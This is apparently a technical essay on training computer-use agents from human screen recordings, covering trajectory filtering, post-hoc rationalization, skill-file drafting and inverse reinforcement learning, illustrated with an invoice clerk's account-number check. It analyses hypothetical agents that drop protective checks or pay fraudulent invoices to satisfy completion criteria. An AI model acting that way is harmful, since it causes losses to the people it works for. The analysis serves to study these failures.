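The filter may do less harm than this suggests. A capable model may well recognize the comparison, since checking bank details is a familiar precaution in accounts departments. Some filter is also necessary, because OpenCUA's contributors were allowed to make mistakes and an agent would otherwise learn to copy their stray clicks. The gain from 11.5% to 15.3% suggests that the reflective approach helps overall, but it measures the combined effect of longer thoughts and error correction, so it doesn't show how the filter affects checks.

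Evidence from outside the pipeline is indirect. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Among the genuine failures, problems with planning and with verification or feedback outnumbered errors in clicking and typing. Agents that had learned from recordings without checks might fail this way, but so might agents with many other weaknesses.

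Finer grading won't necessarily expose the problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores agents on more than 2,800 subgoals instead of only the end result, and Claude Opus 5 drops from 83.4% on OSWorld to 75.7%. One of the failures Dong identifies is taking actions irrelevant to any subgoal. Comparing account numbers could therefore count against the agent unless someone has listed it as a subgoal. Nobody appears to have measured how many protective checks these filters remove, though it would be fairly easy to plant known checks in a set of recordings and count how many remain after filtering.

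### Reasoning and rationalization

Even if every step survives, the thought attached to it may be wrong. Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, distinguish reasoning, the hidden process that led a person to act, from rationalization, an explanation composed once the action is known. Their example is someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but thirst would sooner lead to water. "I like orange juice" explains the choice and also helps to predict the next one. Many explanations fit any single action, and a model that has seen the action can pick any of them. (People also rationalize when they explain their own behavior.)

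Recon scores each explanation by how well a model can predict the person's action from it. First, a model receives the situation and the action and writes four candidate explanations, with instructions not to reveal the action. A model then predicts the action from only the situation and one of the explanations. A judge model compares each prediction with what the person did, and Recon keeps the explanation that led to the closest match. Developers can use the same score as a reward to train a model to write better explanations.

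Zhu and colleagues tried this on conversation, where the "action" is what someone says next. They modeled two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. They added the explanations to a store of past examples, which a model consulted to predict new replies. A judge model compared predictions based on Recon's selected explanations with predictions based on a single explanation written in the ordinary way. Leaving out ties, it preferred Recon's 54.7% of the time with one model and 53.5% with another, where 50% would mean no difference. Two human raters preferred Recon's predictions 60.7% of the time over 100 pairs, while the figure was 52.1% with a judge from another model family. The gain from selection seems real but small. Training with the score as a reward did better, with win rates of up to 70%.

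The team also trained a model to write the explanation and the reply together, rewarding it only when the reply came close to the real one. Its explanations were worse than ordinary ones, winning only 38.4% of comparisons. Rewarding the right action evidently doesn't guarantee a useful reason, so OpenCUA's higher success rate is weak evidence that its thoughts match what the people in the recordings were thinking.

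Zhu and colleagues caution that a selected explanation may still not be the person's true reasoning. For example, the clerk might open the old invoice to compare account numbers or to see how the last payment was labeled. Both explanations predict the same actions whenever the numbers match, so Recon would score them equally until a mismatched number turned up.

Until then, the model can only choose a reason using what it already knows about such work. It might guess the right reason for the comparison, because fraud with altered bank details is common. But general knowledge of accounting is little help in explaining why the large invoices wait until the afternoon, because it doesn't include the fact that a particular manager comes in at noon.

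### Writing a reason with the answer in view

Knowing the answer also changes how a model writes. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a question Q and a finished answer A and must write the reasoning R between them. This reasoning is sampled from P(R | Q, A), but a model trained on it must later reason from the question alone, which is P(R | Q). The training becomes less useful for learning to find answers as the reasoning depends more on having seen them.

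Peng and colleagues measure this dependence, which they call anchoring, in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, not counting words already in the question. Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer guides the writing from one word to the next:

A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R₍<t₎) − H(next token | Q, A, R₍<t₎)]

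H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and R₍<t₎ is the text so far. If seeing the answer makes each next word much more certain, the answer is steering the text, even if no word of it appears there. Probabilistic anchoring asks how much of the answer someone could recover from the finished reasoning:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the answer carries 4 bits of surprise per token without the reasoning and 1 bit with it, the score is (−1 + 4)/4 = 0.75.

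Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5 on the same scale. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to trying not to think of a white bear, since a writer who must avoid an answer has to keep it in mind. The comparison is suggestive, but the measurements don't establish that anything similar happens inside the model.

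In their own method, the model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps that each have a label such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack" and a short description that leaves out specific results. The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. Although the answer remains visible throughout, lexical anchoring fell to 30.3, trajectory anchoring to 33.3 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 40.8.

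Models trained on the text also benefited from the reduction. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary reverse reasoning and 59.5 after training on reasoning from the most developed version of the skeleton method. But its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% before any of this training to 33.3% with ordinary reverse reasoning and 44.2% with the skeleton method. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the training questions, which included little mathematics at that level. Still, training on invented reasoning can evidently leave a model worse at unfamiliar problems than it was before.

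Peng and colleagues describe the style that such training teaches as confident and linear, with little exploration. Wang and colleagues publish an example in which their own agent shows some of this confidence. The agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop, and it reached the right settings page in three steps. It then reasoned that it should visit the Chrome Web Store and sign in to Google, which it called "a necessary step". It soon decided that signing in was unnecessary, went back and found the right switch. The agent justified its wrong clicks as fluently as its right ones, though one case proves little, and the reflective training was meant to produce this kind of recovery.

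Recon favors an explanation from which a model can predict the action, while Peng and colleagues treat a very predictable answer as a sign that the reasoning covertly includes it. To prevent this, Recon instructs the writer not to reveal the action, but a similar instruction backfired in Peng's experiments. Both papers could be right, since a good reason should make an action predictable by pointing to something in the situation, but a disguised description of the action also makes it predictable. Someone using Recon on screen recordings would need to distinguish such reasons from disguised descriptions.

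Neither team worked with screen recordings. Reasoning about a question can be sound no matter who wrote the answer, but the clerk's reason for an action is a fact about the clerk and the company. A sound argument for comparing account numbers could therefore still be the wrong explanation of why this clerk compares them.

### Reading intentions from the screen

*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a person's purpose a model can recover from the screen alone. The researchers recorded 67.5 hours of 54 people working on open-ended tasks in ten applications, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The participants thought aloud as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the narration and video to draft labels for what they were trying to do, and people checked the labels. Eight models then had to infer this from 32 frames of each video segment, without the sound.

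The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly identified the user's state 44.6% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 11%, since there were nine states, such as exploring options, debugging or pausing to assess the work. The most common mistake was to read frustration or debugging as purposeful action or deliberate exploration, with repeated clicks, hesitation and undone changes taken for progress. A model that makes this mistake would write confident reasons for steps that the person took because they were lost.

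Models did better at choosing the user's immediate intention from four options, with a best score of 71.4%. It fell to 65.4% under a stricter measure that required the model to choose the right answer over each wrong one in separate comparisons. These intentions, such as creating a progress bar, describe what the person was doing more than why. Picking from a list is also easier than writing a reason from scratch, as OpenCUA's generator must.

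The models did considerably better when they were told the user's state and intention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right kind of help 55.0% of the time from video alone and 82.8% of the time with this added information. Some of that gain may come from intentions that hint at the answer, but it suggests that these models were much better at using a person's purpose than at inferring it.

Yang and colleagues chose novices as participants to capture confusion and trial and error. An expert would give a model fewer misleading signs of struggle, but experts often act on knowledge that never appears on the screen, so their intentions could be harder to infer. GUIDE can't show which effect is larger, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier. But one of its examples, in which a designer moves an element several times and then puts it back, does apply to experts. Yang and colleagues note that an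 automated agent would treat those moves as redundant, when they are how the designer settles on a preference.

### When an invented reason is enough

Still, an invented reason is often good enough. In many steps of a typical trajectory, the reason is clear from the interface. Someone who wants to manage Chrome's extensions clicks "Extensions" because that is where the menu leads, and a model that writes this down is very likely to be right. Even a wrong reason does no harm if it leads to the same action as the real one in every situation the agent meets. OpenCUA's agents improved with invented thoughts, and a developer who needs routine office tasks done has little reason to care whether those thoughts match what the person was thinking.

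The expected cost of a wrong reason on each task is roughly

p × L

where p is the chance that the invented and real reasons call for different actions, and L is the loss when they do. For the menu click, p is close to zero. If the model invents a purpose for sorting the supplier list, the two reasons may disagree often, but L is a few seconds of wasted time.

In the old invoice example, p is small but L is large. Suppose the model writes that the clerk opens the old invoice to see how the last payment was labeled. An agent that acts on this reason handles 99.5% of invoices correctly but pays the fraudulent ones, so it loses as much to fraud as an agent that doesn't check at all. It would still get a perfect score on a test that contained no fraud.

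The invented reason can also lead the agent to drop the step altogether. If the agent believes the clerk opens old invoices to find a label, it will stop opening them once the payment program fills in labels automatically, and it will have a sensible explanation for stopping. An agent that merely copied the clerk would keep opening them, whether or not it compared anything. If the invented reason goes into a skill file, a person can read and correct it, but they have little cause to ask the clerk about a reason that seems plausible.

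## Turning a recording into a written procedure

A model that drafts a skill file from a recording has to fill in what the recording leaves out, as does a model that writes reasons for training data, but the expert can correct the skill file before an agent uses it. OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill let ordinary users create skill files this way. *Work2Skill* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and four other institutions, describes the whole process, from recording to finished file.

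### From clicks to named controls

The recorder places the video, the input events and any accessibility labels on one timeline, measured from the start of the video. It then groups the raw events into actions such as clicks, drags and scrolls, and links the actions to still images of the screen.

The coordinates of a click don't identify what the person clicked, so on Linux the recorder looks up which controls lie under the pointer. There are usually several, since a button sits inside a panel, which sits inside a window. The recorder favors named controls that a person can operate, and smaller controls over larger ones. If the lookup finds nothing, the recorder can use the nearest accessibility event within three seconds. In one recording, a click became "Left Click push button - Calendar". Such matches are sometimes wrong, so the model that writes the skill file is instructed to treat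 the recording as fallible evidence.

The recorder saves still images mainly when an event occurs, such as a click, the end of a scroll or a change of window. Reading doesn't count as an event. When the invoice clerk opens an old invoice, the recorder will probably save an image of it, but none during the seconds the clerk then spends comparing account numbers. The video includes those seconds, but the model has to process the video to use them.

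### From actions to instructions

A language model writes the skill file, using tools to read files, view images and sample video. It starts with the task instruction, examines the actions and images, writes a draft, and returns to the recording when a step is unclear. For one restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls and looked at 22 still images and 20 video frames.

The model follows a written policy on what to put in the file. It replaces specific details with general descriptions, so the name of a restaurant becomes "the primary restaurant". It must also keep the rule the person used to choose each item. In one task, a user wants to select their three largest positions on a prediction market. A list of the three names would be useless a week later, so the file needs the rule, which is to rank positions by number of shares and break ties by higher cost. The model also keeps calculations,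 thresholds, the order of steps that depend on each other, and completion checks, which are visible signs that a step worked. It drops coordinates, timestamps, and any retries or idle actions that don't show how to recover from a mistake.

The policy's list of things to keep doesn't include the reason for a step. One rule allows the file to tell an agent to make a lasting change only if the task calls for it. That rule could still remove the clerk's incidental habit of exporting the supplier list, which leaves behind a spreadsheet that nobody requested. But the rule about idle actions could also remove the protective check, as OpenCUA's reflector could. *Work2Skill* reports no test of either case.

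Before accepting the file, software checks that it has a name, a description and some instructions, and that the model reread its final version. The software doesn't run the procedure or check whether it is correct.

### What the skill files gained

The researchers collected 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total. Of these, 64 covered tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office work in fictional applications, and 286 covered tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Four models then attempted the tasks with and without skill files, which each model had written for itself. If gᵢ is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, then over N tasks

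score = (100/N) Σ gᵢ

and the success rate is the percentage of tasks with gᵢ = 1. The table gives the scores.

| Model | MyPCBench, no skill | MyPCBench, skill | OSWorld subset, no skill | OSWorld subset, skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
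| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 32.5 | 36.4 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 33.4 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

All four models improved, by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on the OSWorld subset. In both tests, each skill file came from a demonstration of the same task the agent then attempted, so the gains could come from repeating the demonstrated steps.

The last two columns are a better test of whether the skills generalize. The researchers wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task, such as a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia instead of a Friday evening flight to New York, and reused the old skill files. The files still raised scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points. GPT-5.5's gain in success rate shrank from 25.0 percentage points to 9.4, mainly because the model did better on the changed tasks without a skill file. With one, its success rate fell only slightly,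 from 48.4% to 46.9%.

In every variant, though, the instruction stated the new requirements, whereas in practice nobody tells an agent that the account number on an invoice is new. The experiment shows that skill files can work with new values, but it doesn't show that an agent would notice when the reason for a step has started or stopped applying.

Skill files also help more when a more capable model writes them. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from its own skill files but only 1.1 from those written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

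To see which parts of a recording were useful, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write new skill files for the 64 MyPCBench tasks with some of the evidence missing. With all the evidence, it fully completed 31 tasks. Removing the still images, the control names or the input log lowered the score by 5.0 to 10.6 points and the number of completed tasks by 9 to 14. Removing the still images lowered the score most, to 74.6, which is about what GPT-5.5 had scored with no skill file, even though the model could still take frames from the video. Removing the log also removed the markers that show where the person clicked, so that result doesn't isolate the log's effect. A plain list of actions with named controls was more useful than video alone, but neither matched the full evidence.

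The models seldom used the video when they had the still images. GPT-5.5 sampled it about twice per MyPCBench task, Claude Opus 4.8 about once every four tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B almost never. Such limited use was evidently enough for these tasks. But the clerk's pause over the old invoice appears only in the video and as a gap between two timestamps, and most of these models would probably not have looked at the video.

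### The restaurant booking

In one MyPCBench task, the agent has to book a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna. Before confirming, it has to look up three other restaurants in case Cotogna is full and save the top two as favorites. GPT-5.5 attempted the task separately with guidance that three methods produced from the same human demonstration. With guidance from either of the two earlier methods, it scored 55 out of 100. It booked the table correctly but failed the requirements to open three alternatives, view their details, save two, and refresh the page to check that the changes had persisted. With the *Work2Skill* file, it scored 100. The file included instructions to recheck the date and party size after each search, because the application might reset them, and to deal with the alternatives before confirming the booking.

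This result is weak evidence about the value of reasons, because the comparison left out the reasons supplied by one earlier method. In *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model describes each recorded step in four fields: what is on the screen, what the person was thinking, what they did, and what should happen next. *Work2Skill* kept only the field for what the person did in its comparison.

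The missing fields might not have helped much. In a published example, a person clicks the search bar, and the model writes that "the user intends to perform a search". This restates the action without saying when the person would have done something else. The demonstrations were clearly useful. Zhang and colleagues had testers demonstrate a slightly altered version of each of 361 OSWorld tasks, and their agent completed 217 of the originals. On a subset of 30 tasks, it completed 19 with the demonstrations and 11 without. But that test removed all four fields at once, so it can't show what the thoughts contributed.

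### When completion checks help

The restaurant file is full of completion checks, and *Work2Skill* presents them as part of what makes a skill reusable. An experiment at MIT in June 2026 found no benefit from something very similar. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 85 tasks in Google Slides under five conditions. It received either no demonstration or the same recorded actions in one of four formats:

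- a flat list of steps
- a flat list with a label for the type of each step
- steps grouped under named subgoals, such as "Apply bold formatting"
- grouped steps with parameters and with conditions that should hold before and after each subgoal, such as "Title text is bold"

The model attempted each task three times in each setup and passed if it succeeded at least twice. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, like making a slide look more professional, it passed 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with either flat list, and 90.7% with either grouped format. On 42 precisely worded tasks, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every setup. Demonstrations helped only when the instruction was vague, and the added conditions and parameters made no measurable difference.

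The advantage of grouping over a flat list comes from two of the 43 vague tasks. The model could do both on its own but failed them when given the flat list. In one, the list mixed steps for a title with steps for a subtitle, and the model confused them. With grouped steps, the model also completed six tasks that it had failed on its own, but it completed the same six with the flat list. Grouping therefore seems to prevent some of the harm a confusing demonstration can do, though two tasks are too few to be sure.

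The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the MIT setup gave the model no way to use a completion check. The model wrote its whole plan at once, and software carried it out through Google's programming interface. The model never saw the slides between steps, so it couldn't confirm that the title was bold before going on. The evaluation covered only the finished slides. In *Work2Skill*, the agent saw new screenshots as it worked and could correct a field that had been reset. MyPCBench also awards points for checking, such as refreshing the page in the restaurant task or confirming where a card ended up after moving it on a project board. An agent can therefore gain points by following completion checks even when it finds nothing wrong.

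*Work2Skill* also didn't test skill files with the completion checks removed, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the checks. They probably help an agent that can see the screen and fix the problems it finds, but neither study establishes this.

### Letting the user correct the draft

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do when they can edit a procedure drafted from their own demonstration. Its browser extension turns a demonstration into a diagram of subtasks, which the user can rearrange, delete or reword. Twelve participants each did three web tasks, one by demonstrating it, one by typing a prompt, and one by building the diagram by hand. The first attempt was satisfactory for 9 of the 12 with a demonstration, 7 with a prompt, and 10 with a hand-built diagram. The sample is too small to rank the methods.

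Some participants corrected mistakes by rearranging subtasks before running them. Others noticed a mistake only when the result was wrong, as when the agent used the wrong departure details for a trip. Users wouldn't discover a missing protective check from the results, which look right until the rare harm occurs. The diagrams also couldn't represent conditions or loops, so a user could at best describe a condition in the text of one subtask. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system "primarily captures how actions are executed" and leaves out much of the context that would explain why.

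*UI-Mate* (2026), a computer-use agent from Tencent, has a similar editing feature called Demo2Workflow. A model describes each recorded action using images taken when it happened and afterward, then groups the actions into named subtasks for the user to revise. The application stores the user's edits separately from the model's text, so neither overwrites the other. In principle, this would also let a later reader tell which lines a person wrote and which a model inferred.

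When the agent follows such a workflow, it sees a checklist of all the subtasks, but it sees details and a completion criterion only for the current one. It moves on when the screen meets that criterion. On 33 office tasks, demonstrations of the same tasks raised the rate of full completion from 17.2% to 35.4%. Most of that evidence is about repeating a task. In a pilot with demonstrations of ten related but different tasks, the results were not yet stable. The people who prepared the same-task demonstrations also removed redundant interactions, which could also remove protective checks, as the automatic filters in training pipelines can.

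Editing a drafted procedure works only if the user knows what is missing. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which compares procedures written by experts with ones drafted from a single recording, warns that unstated assumptions about the work may be hard to see in a recording or absent from it. In *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), the user adds domain knowledge to the draft in a separate stage.

### Completion checks and protective checks

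An instruction in a skill file to look at something on the screen can be a completion check, which tests whether the task was done, or a protective check, which tests whether it should be done. A file with many completion checks may still contain no protective checks.

Suppose an agent pays the one fraudulent invoice in 200, and the company loses 1,000 units. Every completion check still passes. The payment program marks the invoice "Paid", the amount is correct, and the status is still there after a refresh. Even if the agent compares the account number in the payment window with the one on the invoice, they match, because the invoice lists the fraudster's account.

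The two kinds of check also need different information. A completion check compares the result with the instruction, and a drafting model has both. Writing a protective check requires knowing what could go wrong and what evidence would reveal it. The check must also come before the payment, while the agent can still stop.

A completion check can undermine a protective check. The restaurant file ends with the instruction to "Stop only after the primary reservation is confirmed" and the favorites are saved, which suits a restaurant booking. But if an invoice file ended with "Stop only after every invoice is marked Paid", an agent that withheld a suspicious payment would not have finished its task, and it might go back and pay.

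Skill files contain more than completion checks. The restaurant file, for example, has a rule against booking a different time if the requested one is unavailable, unless the task allows it. This rule prevents a lasting mistake, and it could well have come from the model's general knowledge. But it still judges the agent's action by what the user asked for, so a rule like it wouldn't stop the agent from paying the fraudulent invoice, which the user asked it to pay.

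*Work2Skill* excluded OSWorld tasks that nobody could complete and discarded demonstrations that didn't end in success, so its material contained little that could teach an agent to refuse. Both choices make sense for measuring whether agents finish tasks. For recorded invoice work, a similar filter might discard the only recording in which the clerk refuses to pay.

### A skill file for the invoices

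Suppose a model receives the instruction "Pay this morning's supplier invoices" and a recording of the clerk handling 20 invoices, none of them fraudulent. The largest invoice the clerk pays in the morning is for 9,400, and the smallest they leave until the afternoon is for 11,200. A good skill file might contain the lines in this table.

| Line in the skill file | What the recording supports | What the model must guess |
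|---|---|---|
| Open the last paid invoice from the same supplier. | The clerk did this before every payment. | Whether the payment depends on it |
| Compare the two account numbers. | Both numbers appeared on the screen. | That the clerk compared these, and not the amounts or payment terms |
| If the numbers differ, do not pay, and tell the finance manager. | Nothing | The condition, the response and the person to tell |
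| Leave invoices above 10,000 until the afternoon. | The limit lies between 9,400 and 11,200. | The exact limit and the reason for it |
| Click "Approve payment" and check that the status is "Paid". | The button's name and the screen that followed | Nothing |
| Stop when every invoice is paid or on hold. | The clerk eventually paid all of them. | That an invoice may stay on hold |

The recording fully supports only the line with the completion check. It doesn't support the line that prevents the loss at all, although a capable model might still guess most of that line from general knowledge. Under the *Work2Skill* policy, a model that lacks evidence should write a check that the agent can perform on the screen or state the limitation, and not invent hidden requirements. For the third line, it could write, "The recording contains no invoice with a different account number. If you find one,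 ask before paying."

That wording protects the company even if the model is wrong about why the clerk opens old invoices. Suppose that, besides the one fraudulent invoice in 200, one in 50 has a new account number for an innocent reason, such as a change of bank, and that each question costs 5 units of someone's time. Questions then cost an average of

(1/200 + 1/50) × 5 = 0.125 units

per invoice. With 1 unit for the comparison itself, the total is 1.125 units, compared with an average loss of 5 from paying without checking. This assumes that whoever answers can recognize the fraud.

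The line about large invoices is harder to write safely. Using the lower limit of 9,400 and waiting until the afternoon would be harmless on most days. But if the delay exists because a manager has to approve large payments, the agent also needs instructions for when the manager is away. The recording shows neither the manager nor the approval, so the model has no visible condition to put in the file.

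## Inferring goals and constraints from choices

Each step in a recording took time the expert could have spent on something else, so even a puzzling step is informative. The invoice clerk probably wouldn't open an old invoice before every payment unless it seemed worth the trouble. Inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this reasoning by inferring a reward function, a numerical score for what matters in a task, that would make the observed behavior a sensible choice. An agent with the right reward function could work out what to do in situations the recording doesn't show, such as when the manager is on leave.

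### States, actions, rewards and values

The calculation needs a model of how someone with known goals would act. A state is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. An action leads from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward r(s, a) is the immediate gain or cost of taking action a in state s. The value of an action also includes its later consequences:

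Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onward by acting as well as possible. The sum covers every possible next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can be 1 for a task as short as paying an invoice.

For the invoice clerk, paying without comparing the account numbers has a value of −5, the average loss to fraud. Comparing them first has a value of −1 because of the effort it takes, so it is better by 4 units.

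In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers write the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addresses the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from observed actions. The paper already identifies the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. For example, if the reward is always zero, every behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the expert's behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

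### Allowing for imperfect experts

Real experts make mistakes, so later methods treat good actions as likely rather than certain. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum is over all the actions b available in that state. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function R after a series of observed choices:

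P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function was beforehand. A prior might favor reward functions in which most states are neutral, or in which a few goal states are worth a lot. The result is a range of possible reward functions instead of a single one. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads by chance to one of three others, and any of the three could be the expert's goal.

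Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same exponential rule to whole trajectories:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(β R) over every trajectory the person could have taken. This distribution adds the fewest preferences beyond those needed to match the average features of the observed behavior. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, each gets a probability of one third. A model that applies the rule at each junction can give them unequal probabilities. If two of the routes share their first road, it might give those two a quarter each and the third a half, although the driver has no reason to prefer the third.

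Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, each described by features such as speed limit, number of lanes and the turns at its end. The method adjusted a weight for each feature until the routes it predicted had the same average features as the drivers' routes. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the route it rated most likely overlapped the actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

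The method has since been used at a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also show that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics. In one study they describe, economists inferred what Danish car owners wanted under very high taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict how people would respond to tax rates that Denmark had never tried. An agent in a changed office similarly needs to know how the expert would respond to conditions that the recording doesn't contain.

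### Two explanations for the clerk's check

Suppose an observer has two explanations for why the clerk compares account numbers. Under the fraud hypothesis, the check is worth 4 units because of the losses it prevents. Under the enjoyment hypothesis, the clerk simply likes checking, and the observer assigns that pleasure a net value of 4 as well. With β = 1, the chance that the clerk checks an ordinary invoice is

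e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 98.2%

under either hypothesis. Each recorded check therefore supports both equally, and if the observer began by thinking them equally likely, 60 or 60,000 ordinary invoices won't change that.

Now suppose the company moves some suppliers to a locked record, and the payment program takes their account numbers from it automatically. The clerk already knows that these accounts are right. A check prevents nothing, but the clerk still loses 1 unit by making it, so its value under the fraud hypothesis is −1. A clerk who likes checking gets the same pleasure from it as before.

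| | Fraud hypothesis | Enjoyment hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a check, ordinary supplier | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that the clerk checks | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Value of a check, verified supplier | −1 | 4 |
| Chance that the clerk checks | 26.9% | 98.2% |
| Chance that the clerk skips the check | 73.1% | 1.8% |

If the clerk skips the check for one verified supplier, the evidence favors the fraud hypothesis by 73.1 to 1.8, or about 41 to 1. An observer who started with even odds would be almost 98% sure of it. If the clerk does check, the evidence favors enjoyment, but only by about 3.7 to 1, because a clerk who worries about fraud might still make a needless check that takes so little effort.

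One invoice from a verified supplier is therefore more informative than any number of ordinary ones, because the agent needs varied examples to identify the expert's reasons. The taxi records were useful partly because the trips had many starting points and destinations, so the drivers kept facing new trade-offs between the same features.

The same reasoning applies to the large invoices that the clerk leaves until the afternoon. If the manager comes in at nine one morning and the clerk pays the large invoices at a quarter past, neither a shortage of cash before midday nor a preference for paying them after lunch is still a good explanation for the usual delay. Several months of recordings may include such days by chance, and someone can also arrange them.

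The ratio of 41 to 1 compares only two hypotheses. A third possibility is that the clerk opens old invoices to see how the last payment was labeled, and skips this for suppliers in the locked record because the program fills in the label. This label hypothesis predicts the skipped check as well as the fraud hypothesis does, so the observer needs a case where the two predict different actions.

An agent may have to act before the evidence shows which hypothesis is correct. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy under uncertainty is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, a check on a verified supplier has an average value of (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5, so the agent would keep checking. It would stop once it was more than 80% sure of the fraud hypothesis, and one skipped check would be enough to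 make it that sure. The calculation assumes that the agent should pursue whatever the clerk values, but a company has little reason to pay for an agent that makes checks because the clerk enjoys them.

### Inferring what the expert avoids

Many rules at work are prohibitions, like not paying an invoice without a second approval. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for such rules directly. They assume that the observer already knows the ordinary goal of the task, like reaching a destination by a short route, and ask which prohibitions would best explain why the expert didn't pursue it in the easiest way. Under a set of constraints C, the probability of a trajectory is

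P(τ | C) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z(C) if C allows τ, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) adds up only the trajectories that C allows. Forbidding something the expert never did makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the recorded behavior more likely. The gain is largest when the forbidden behavior would otherwise have been tempting. For example, if people regularly walk around an empty patch of floor on their way to a door, something probably stops them from crossing it.

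The constraint set that best fits the recordings would forbid everything that isn't in them. To avoid that, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever rules out the most behavior that was expected but not observed. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, and on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The volunteers' ordinary goal was inferred from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. On the grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so few demonstrations would have included that move even without the ban.

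For the invoices, suppose the observer knows only that the clerk wants to pay suppliers with as little effort as possible and has never heard of invoice fraud. A check then looks like a pure cost of 1 unit. With β = 1, the clerk should check only 26.9% of the time, and the chance of 20 checks in a row is

0.269²⁰ ≈ 4 in a trillion.

If a rule forbids paying before opening the supplier's last invoice, that chance rises to 1. Constraint inference can therefore show that the check matters even when the recordings contain no fraud, so it is a promising way to find unstated safety rules.

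However, the same calculation turns the clerk's sorting into a rule. If the clerk loses 1 unit each morning by sorting the supplier list and does it on 20 mornings out of 20, a ban on paying from an unsorted list fits just as well. The method detects that the clerk avoids something, but not the reason. This may be acceptable as a fallback, because following an unnecessary rule takes a little effort, while dropping a necessary one loses an average of 5 units per invoice.

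The rule is also limited to what the observer includes in the state. If the state records that the clerk opened the old invoice but not that they compared two numbers, the agent will learn to open and close the invoice without comparing them. Recordings in which the numbers always match give no evidence for the most important rule, never to pay when they differ, because the clerk had no opportunity to break it.

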